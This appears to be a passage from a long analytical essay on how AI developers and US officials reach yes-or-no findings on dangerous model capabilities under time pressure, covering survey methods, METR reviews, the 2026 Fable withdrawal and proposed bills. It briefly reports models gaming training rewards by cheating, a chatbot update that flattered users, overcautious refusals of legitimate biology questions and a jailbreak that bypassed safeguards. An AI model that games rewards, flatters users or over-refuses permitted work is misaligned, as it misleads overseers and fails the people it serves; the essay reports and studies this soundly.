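Delaying a release leaves customers, some of whom do medical or security work, without a better product, and a competitor may fill the gap with a model it tested less. Amodei makes a version of this argument in the reply Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic hopes to raise industry standards by example, and he thinks this works far better when the company is at the frontier. He also lists Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model among the costly things it has done for safety.

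The argument that a company should keep its release date because falling behind would reduce its good influence applies to every release, so it can't help the company judge when testing has become too thin. It also works best for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, and most companies believe they are.

Many people who work under these schedules want someone to slow the pace. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic has said it would like the industry to adopt a verifiable way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible. Coordination would address much of Amodei's worry, because no company would lose its place by waiting if every company waited, but it would not help the customers who have to wait.

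A pause can give a company time to find problems it had missed. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could win by cheating. It said it restored them only after fixing them. In some cases, it also found that human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. After the July incidents, it paused its riskier environments again for several weeks, and according to Casar, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. These examples don't show how long a pause should last.

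Another argument for keeping the date is that release itself provides evidence. OpenAI has long defended gradual deployment by arguing that nobody can predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use a model. This argument is supported by what happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Release exposed the problem quickly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the update. But OpenAI had also launched it even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, so there was some evidence of the problem before release.

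Releasing a model to learn about its problems makes sense when the harm is small and the company can undo it. The harm from a flattering chatbot is mostly small and reversible, though perhaps not for every user who took its advice. But if a model helps someone make a weapon, the weapon will still exist after the company withdraws the model. Companies can reduce the risk by first giving a model to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, and watching what happens before they release it more widely.

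Companies also have to examine the evidence they hold. Anthropic had the record of the January break-in before it released Opus 4.6, but found it only after another company's disclosure prompted a search and an outside investigator needed the files.

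## Turning weak evidence into a threshold finding

When testing time runs out, somebody has to use the results to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The finding must be yes or no, although the scores, examples and opinions that tests produce all vary by degree.

A threshold finding determines what a company must do next. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) examined how much harm Claude Opus 4 could do through misaligned actions. Anthropic had already determined that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, so it called the report "not currently load-bearing" under its safety policy, meaning that the policy did not require the report's argument to be right.

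The research threshold matters because AI models that improve AI could speed up the creation of their successors. Anthropic warned in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that such acceleration could upset the balance of power between nations, or lead to catastrophe if the models had dangerous goals. The company rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because it believed the model could not do its researchers' work.

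### When models pass the tests

Evidence for a "no" usually comes from failure, because a model that lacks a skill a researcher's job requires can't do the job. Passing a test proves less, since tests are usually easier than the job. When a model passes, the test no longer supports a "no", but it doesn't establish a "yes". Testers call a test saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

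Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research. One of them measured how much a model could speed up a piece of code. According to SmarterX, an AI education and research company, Anthropic had set the threshold at a 300-fold speedup, which represented about 40 hours of human work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. Few people would conclude from this that the model could replace a research department, but Anthropic could no longer use a low score to rule that out.

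Outside testers had the same trouble with the next generation. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not establish one without developing more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success. The results also fitted the existing trend, as did a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

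That was a reasonable judgement, and METR was open about what its tests had failed to show. But an assessor who relies on the trend will be slow to notice a model that breaks it. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests were saturated. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

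Eleven people chose it and five did not. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR, which was reviewing the risk report, that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it dropped the objection from its updated review.

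The correction leaves a larger problem, which is that 15 people who each saw a 2% chance would have given the same answer as 15 people who each saw a 45% chance. Estimates of 2% would be good evidence for ruling out the capability, while estimates of 45% would be a reason for alarm. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

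METR also criticised the wording. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter level of protection at stake, and staff read in the first sentence that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it plausible that this framing nudged people towards lower estimates. It classed the framing and the small sample as minor issues, and the coarse answers as a significant one.

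METR also doubted that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. An error in that direction would lead staff to overrate a model, so it doesn't suggest that Anthropic's finding was too reassuring. But METR was especially sceptical when people who had not used a model much guessed how much better it could do with improved tools, and those guesses could easily be too low.

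Another criticism was that the survey's main question, whether the model could take over a junior colleague's job, could miss a large acceleration of research. AI could write all the code and run all the experiments while humans chose what to study, without replacing anyone. SmarterX reported that the same 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. The average was 152%, which means getting about two and a half times as much done.

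A rough calculation suggests that this omission did not make the February conclusion wrong. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally. Progress in algorithms then rises with the square root of labour. If AI multiplied labour by 2.52, algorithms would improve

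√2.52 ≈ 1.6 times

as fast. Progress in AI as a whole would speed up by less, because some of it comes from training on more computing power. Dramatic acceleration would need considerably more than the staff reported. The calculation takes their estimates at face value, though, which is what METR warned against.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but not because of the survey. It relied mostly on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic could not have cited that public use when it released the model in February, and later evidence supported its conclusion better than its own evidence did.

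The executive summary also stated the conclusion more strongly than the body of the report. In the section on automated research, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of full automation, but the summary said the model was "far from" it. A model can be neither very close to a threshold nor far from it, and a survey whose lowest answer is "under 50%" can't show whether the model was far away. The Iraq estimate had the same fault on a much larger scale, with key judgements stated more confidently than the text they summarised.

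### Rechecking only the alarming answers

It was sensible to ask the five what they had meant, since a confusing question produces mistaken answers, but Anthropic apparently didn't ask the other 11. Some people had answered too high because they had an easier threshold in mind than the real one. If any of the 11 had a harder one in mind and answered too low, nobody would have discovered the mistake.

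An illustration with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose six of 16 people really think the threshold is near and ten do not. Everyone misreads the question one time in five, and a misreading reverses the answer. On average this produces

10 × 0.2 = 2 false alarms

and

6 × 0.2 = 1.2 false reassurances.

Before anyone checks, the expected number of alarming answers is 6 − 1.2 + 2 = 6.8. If the company rechecks only those answers and finds every misreading, it removes the two false alarms but keeps the 1.2 false reassurances. The expected count then falls to 4.8, below the true number of 6, even if nobody lies or feels pressured. Leaving every answer alone would have been more accurate, and rechecking all of them would have given exactly 6.

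One-sided checking does less damage when few people are really worried. If only one of the 16 thinks the threshold is near, misreadings produce an average of three false alarms and 0.2 false reassurances. The unchecked count is then 3.8, and rechecking only the alarming answers lowers it to 0.8, much closer to the true count of 1. Anthropic's follow-up may therefore have improved its result. But this defence depends on few employees being worried, which is what the company was running the survey to find out.

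In the medical experiments by Ditto and Lopez, people were slower to accept an unwelcome test result and looked harder for reasons to doubt it. Anthropic's follow-up shows the same pattern, which fits pressure for a particular answer better than pressure for any answer at all. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that people naturally question an unexpected answer that could change the finding but not an expected one.

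METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. After Anthropic described the follow-ups, METR saw no reason to expect that they had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had received only summaries of them. Anthropic had also disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card, so it was not trying to hide them. The best criticism of the survey is that its method would have leaned towards "no" even if everyone had been honest and felt no pressure. Sending follow-up messages to the other eleven respondents as well would have fixed most of that bias.

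### "Less than two" or "roughly two"

By August 2026, Anthropic had a different threshold for AI research. According to Cotra, the version of the policy that took effect in July set two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation is the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input.

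Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident in this finding than before. The reason was again that its best internal tests were saturating.

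Anthropic had shared a version with METR that expressed more doubt. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in this private text Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

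METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because people set an early warning below the point at which they expect disaster. Anthropic had described a doubling as a possible early warning, but it most feared a compounding acceleration that would multiply the effective resources behind AI development at least a thousandfold within a year.

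On the same day, METR published a study of the company's progress up to October. AP (2026) summarised it as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. METR also says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence, most of which Anthropic kept confidential, had several plausible interpretations.

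With a range that wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Suppose the true figure has a 90% chance of being between 1.3 and 3, and the best guess is 1.97, about the middle of that range in proportional terms. The true figure then has about a 48% chance of being above 2. A best guess of 2.03 would raise that chance to about 52% and change the finding from "no" to "yes". Anthropic's public statement was defensible on its central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean the company was safely below the line.

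Even with a perfect measurement, people could have disagreed about what the threshold requires. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That falls short if AI alone must double the pace of progress. But Cotra's description suggests that the total pace must double and AI must be a plausible cause, and a doubling mostly due to AI would meet that requirement.

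The baseline matters too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. AI was already helping researchers for some of that time. If it had made them 10% faster, progress at twice the rate of that period would be 2.2 times as fast as progress without AI. Any assessor would have many defensible choices like this to make, whether or not they wanted a particular answer.

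Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic was more guarded, telling investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That is more useful than "not yet", because it lets readers know to expect a change and doesn't imply that anyone can tell 1.97 from 2.

### Treating an open question as a yes

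In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had weak evidence about the biological and chemical weapons risks of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and they acted as if the models had crossed the threshold. Under this default, a company that wants the lighter rules has to produce evidence that its model is below the threshold. Saturated tests then lead to more protection, whereas they would lead to none if the company first needed proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

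Anthropic continued in this direction in 2026 with CB-1, a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the threshold as "likely crossed". The model could supply specific, actionable information that might help even experts. Anthropic did not need to prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, which would have been difficult and unwise to test.

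A simple calculation shows when the default makes sense. Suppose extra safeguards cost 10 units and would prevent an expected loss of 200 if the model really has the dangerous ability. They are worth having whenever the chance that it does is above

10 ÷ 200 = 5%.

A company in this position needs to know whether the chance is nearer 1% or 10%. It could not have learned this from Anthropic's survey, because the lowest answer was "under 50%". If the safeguards cost 100 units, the dividing line would be 50%, and the same survey would be much more useful.

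Companies probably found the default easier to adopt for weapons than for research because the safeguards were less demanding. Anthropic already had filters that block dangerous biology questions, and most customers never ask any. The measures it plans for automated research are far more ambitious. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, they include unconventional security projects against the world's best-resourced attackers and an "eyes on everything" system for recording and checking all critical AI development. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to completing them. A company in that position has much more reason to hope its assessor will answer "no", and the assessor is probably aware of this.

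The default also has drawbacks. A model may refuse legitimate biologists' questions even though nobody has shown that it could help a terrorist. If a company treats every capable model as over the threshold, outsiders can no longer learn much from the label about what each model can do. And once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to find out whether it needed them. This last problem is avoidable, since OpenAI kept testing Astra after tightening security around the model.

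The July version of Anthropic's research threshold goes part of the way towards this default. It requires only a plausible link between AI and the acceleration, not proof that AI caused it, and it can be met if the company expects a doubling but hasn't yet observed one. But someone still has to judge whether the pace has doubled, and in August the judgement was "not yet".

### Changing the threshold

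Anthropic introduced version 3 of its safety policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. According to *Section 2*, the new policy put less weight on ruling capability thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Later revisions changed the thresholds, and the August report lists new wording for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

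There are good reasons to let companies revise their thresholds. They wrote the early ones before anyone had seen the models they would apply to, and some turned out to measure the wrong thing. A threshold about replacing an entry-level researcher would miss a model that made every existing researcher five times faster. METR raised this problem in its review of the February report, and the July threshold addresses it. Companies that could never relax a rule would also be reluctant to write strict ones, as Mowshowitz acknowledges.

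A company can also change a threshold to avoid a finding it doesn't want. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions so far. He still objects because companies promised in advance to do certain things if certain events occurred. He expects people rushing towards a release to find reasons why a particular event shouldn't count, so he wants a much higher bar for changing the rules, especially when a finding is pending.

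Kruglanski's theory suggests that a person who freezes on an answer will usually reinterpret new evidence to fit it. A company that controls the threshold can also reinterpret the question. Reinterpreting the question is harder to spot, because each finding may be correct under the rules in force at the time.

Anthropic's changes to its research threshold are a mixed case. The February survey asked about replacing an entry-level researcher, but in August the company argued that its models could not "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", a much higher bar. Mowshowitz notes that by then a substantial number of engineers thought AI could potentially replace junior staff within several months. In February, an answer like that would have prompted a follow-up message. The August report also included a new test of the models' ability to diagnose problems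 that Anthropic's researchers had once solved. Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thought a full substitute for its researchers would score about 85%.

On the other hand, the new rule about doubling made a "yes" more likely, which counts against the idea that Anthropic rewrote the rule to avoid an unwelcome answer. *Autonomy Threat Models*, another part of the outside summary, shows that Anthropic was already concerned about models that "dramatically accelerate" research as well as models that automate it. By November the company was telling investors that it might soon meet that part of the threshold.

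The changes on biological weapons are harder to defend on this ground. Mowshowitz observes that the new threshold for novel weapons depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He accepts that this is the main danger but worries about ignoring the others. A model that helped an attacker in another way might not cross the threshold.

Companies could make such changes easier to judge by reporting each finding under both the old and new wording for at least one more report. If the answer was "yes" under the old wording and "no" under the new, the company would have to explain why the old question was a bad one, and readers could decide whether they believed the explanation.

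## Government assessments with deadlines and power to block

A government that doubts a company's assessment can take the model off the market. American law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing an AI model, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article on the legal website Lawfare, described the Trump administration's new arrangements as "de facto" licensing. The rules were still secret, so outsiders didn't know who could read them, which models they covered, or whether they stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

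In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes much the same argument.

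Some of the best evidence for this view comes from officials. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" one of the models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know there are "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

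### Who tests, and what kind of answer they give

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It can also test models after release, and companies may provide them with safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). Removing safeguards lets testers see what a model can do, rather than only what the public could get it to do. CAISI can't block a release itself, so its findings serve as advice to the company and to officials who have other powers.

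Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation, because it can't reach findings about a model it doesn't have, however much time it is given. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

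In the European Union, the developer is the first to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on sale, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. If the report isn't ready, a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish within 15 business days. The model can go on sale in the meantime, so the extension doesn't allow more time to decide whether to release it. The European Commission can step in later and require changes or a withdrawal.

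### Thirty days of access

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing AI models. A developer can ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get it early. The public might have to wait longer.

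Trump's order requires a yes or no on whether a model is covered, but not on whether a covered model is safe. It has no rule for what happens if officials are still worried on day 30. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Officials who run out of time must therefore let the release go ahead, persuade the company to wait, or use some other power.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May set a time limit of up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and Trump signed an order for 30. That looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take. GPT-4's testers reportedly needed two months to find some of its dangers, which is within the draft's limit but longer than the signed order allows.

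Officials finished the framework in early August but showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an earlier agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials have a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a company could train a model to pass them. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that they could keep the tests classified and still publish a rule that tells developers whether the government is reviewing them.

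### How two models came off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the British institute and others had helped to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. A person close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release.

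Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it on 11 June. The next day, officials pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model. According to The AI Daily Brief, he asked for more time and information, while officials cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings as proof. Anthropic's side describes a 90-minute deadline, but the White House says it acted as a last resort after hours of asking.

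Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening.

| Date | What happened | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce imposes controls; Anthropic withdraws both models | Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, but no order or reasons from the government |
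| 15–16 June | Reporters obtain Lutnick's letter | The legal basis and a stated risk, but no test results |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | A second letter, seen by reporters, stating that safeguards were appropriate |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Anthropic's own tests and its description of new safeguards |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models | Officials' conclusions, without the results behind them |

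Lutnick said the risk was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. The essay also questioned whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it.

A jailbreak that anyone could use doesn't seem to explain a worry about foreign spies in particular, and Herrera and Nolan describe another possible source. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organisations to the 111 they had approved for access to an earlier Mythos model. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable came out.

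Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the demonstration alone was a poor reason to withdraw Fable and leave the other models on sale. Officials could answer that a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is stronger, because a better prompt might get more out of it, but someone would have to look for that prompt to show this.

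Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that the government had run its own tests and that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if officials wanted even stronger safeguards, but outsiders could not check this.

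At the July hearing, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the controls and said they rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision, and he said the law didn't require them to.

### Closing early on alarm

As the experiments on deadlines suggested, time pressure can lead people to alarming conclusions as well as reassuring ones. An official who hears on Thursday that a model is dangerous and orders its withdrawal on Friday may have seized on the first alarming explanation, or may have made a sensible emergency decision while knowing that the danger was uncertain.

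Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. If it does, each day on the market causes 50 units of harm, while withdrawal costs legitimate users 8 units a day. The expected harm of leaving the model on sale is

0.2 × 50 = 10 units a day,

so they should withdraw it, even though the jailbreak is probably harmless. If a test then shows that older models can do the same thing, the chance might fall to 4% and the expected harm to 2 units a day. The officials should now restore the model. They could be right to act on the first day and wrong to keep the controls a week later, so an emergency order needs a date by which somebody must look at the evidence again. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

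Officials reconsidered and lifted the controls in stages over less than three weeks, which is poor evidence of freezing. It is much harder to tell whether they had seized on an early answer. If the government did approve Fable before launch, its testers may have decided too early that it was safe, and other officials may have decided too early that it was dangerous a few days later. Or possibly neither group made a mistake, because Amazon's discovery was new evidence.

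Without the results of the government's pre-launch tests and the NSA's review of Amazon's report, outsiders can't tell whether the approval was careful or whether the alarm was well-founded. It would also help to know whether anyone in government had tried the jailbreak on other models before the letter went out.

Officials had an intelligence review and a warning from a major investor in Anthropic. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with the company over military use of its models. The record doesn't show how much each of these influenced the decision, and it would be a mistake to infer a motive from its speed. Because of the secrecy, most of the detailed evidence came from Anthropic, which badly wanted its products back. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company on 14 June, presumably without seeing the NSA's review.

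### What three bills would do with an open question

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. The news site Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what happens when the regulator doesn't know whether a model is dangerous.

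Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. If a regulator can only block models, a model with unresolved safety questions can normally go on sale, because someone has to find a danger before stopping it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so unresolved questions would have the same immediate effect as a rejection. Developers would then have good reason to supply evidence quickly, while the regulator would have less reason to hurry.

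The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could start work long before a model was finished, so the last few weeks would matter less. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, and a developer could release many more models in that time.

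These provisions leave open whether a regulator could attach conditions to an approval or extend its review. That depends on the detailed wording, which Congress could still change in all three. The wording matters because officials have already improvised conditional approvals. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June let listed organisations use Mythos 5 but kept Fable off the market, and that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". When he lifted the remaining controls, he noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future model releases too, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic couldn't point to a published standard for when it had done enough.

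Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A temporary restriction is reasonable when a model's risks are not yet known, as long as it expires unless officials produce better evidence.

### The case for a date and a yes or no

A fixed period and a binary ruling can force an assessor to sound more certain than the evidence allows. But their absence in June led to what Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. A company that knows a review will take 30 days can plan around it, as can a hospital that wants to use the model.

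Fixed rules also make it easier to treat companies equally. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. If every developer gets the same period and has to answer the same question, officials will find it harder to speed up the process for a company they like or delay it for one they are fighting.

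The best argument for a deadline may be that it prevents endless delay. There is always another test to run, so an official who never has to rule can keep a model off the market without calling it dangerous. Once the official has to rule, the company can challenge a refusal in court, and somebody is answerable if an approved model does harm. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

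Evidence from drug regulation suggests that deadlines can compromise safety. The US Food and Drug Administration has had deadlines for reviewing drugs since the 1990s. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed some of their data.

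A government could keep most of the benefits of a deadline by requiring a decision on time while letting the finding stay uncertain. With a 30-day deadline, for example, an official would have to permit the release, with or without stated conditions, forbid it, or take a single extension of fixed length and publish the reason. The 30 days should start only when the testers have full access, or a developer could use up the period by handing over the model late. The official would also report how likely the danger seemed and how good the evidence was. American intelligence agencies did something similar in 2021, when President Biden gave them 90 days to report on the origins of COVID-19 and they answered on time that they still disagreed.

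## What tests of structured dissent show

An assessor who answers on time and reports how good the evidence is still needs somebody to look for reasons the answer might be wrong. Structured dissent is any procedure that gives a person the task or the right to argue against the favoured conclusion. An AI company could adopt most versions at little expense, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

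### Five ways to organise an objection

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's view, whatever he or she thinks of it. The role is meant to interrupt easy agreement, in which people hold back objections because no one else has raised any.

A rival team gets the same evidence as the main team and writes its own assessment. People who have worked together for years may share an assumption they no longer notice, and newcomers might not hold it. A recorded minority view, such as the State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme, is meant to keep a disagreement visible to decision-makers.

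In a premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Pointing out flaws, which might otherwise look disloyal, becomes part of the task. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the method in 2010 on people judging a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if they had been overconfident.

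Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop people from collecting support for a favourite explanation without noticing that the same evidence fits its rivals. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process", though researchers had barely begun to test it.

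Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model can break into well-defended computer systems. The percentages below are invented. Each one is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if the hypothesis at the top of its column is true.

| Evidence | The model can't do it | The model can do it |
|---|---|---|
| It scored low on the standard test | Consistent (80%) | Consistent (40%) |
| Outside testers couldn't get it to break in | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (45%) |
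| It solved one very hard task after a tester rewrote the instructions | Inconsistent (20%) | Consistent (60%) |

Filling in the table is useful in itself. It shows that a capable model would also have scored low 40% of the time, so the low score doesn't prove that the model is harmless, though the assessor may have thought it did.

Heuer's rule then favours "can", because no evidence counts against it and one piece counts against "can't". The percentages favour the opposite answer. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the chance of seeing all of them is

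0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.144

if the model can't do it, and

0.4 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.108

if it can. An assessor who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of "can't" at 0.144 ÷ 0.252, or about 57%. Heuer's rule misses this because it ignores how much better the first two pieces of evidence fit "can't".

The result also depends on where the assessor draws the line between consistent and inconsistent evidence. If 40% and 45% count as inconsistent, "can" has two pieces of evidence against it and the rule gives the opposite answer. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) criticises the method for ignoring supporting evidence and for leaving this line vague.

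### A devil's advocate against no critic at all

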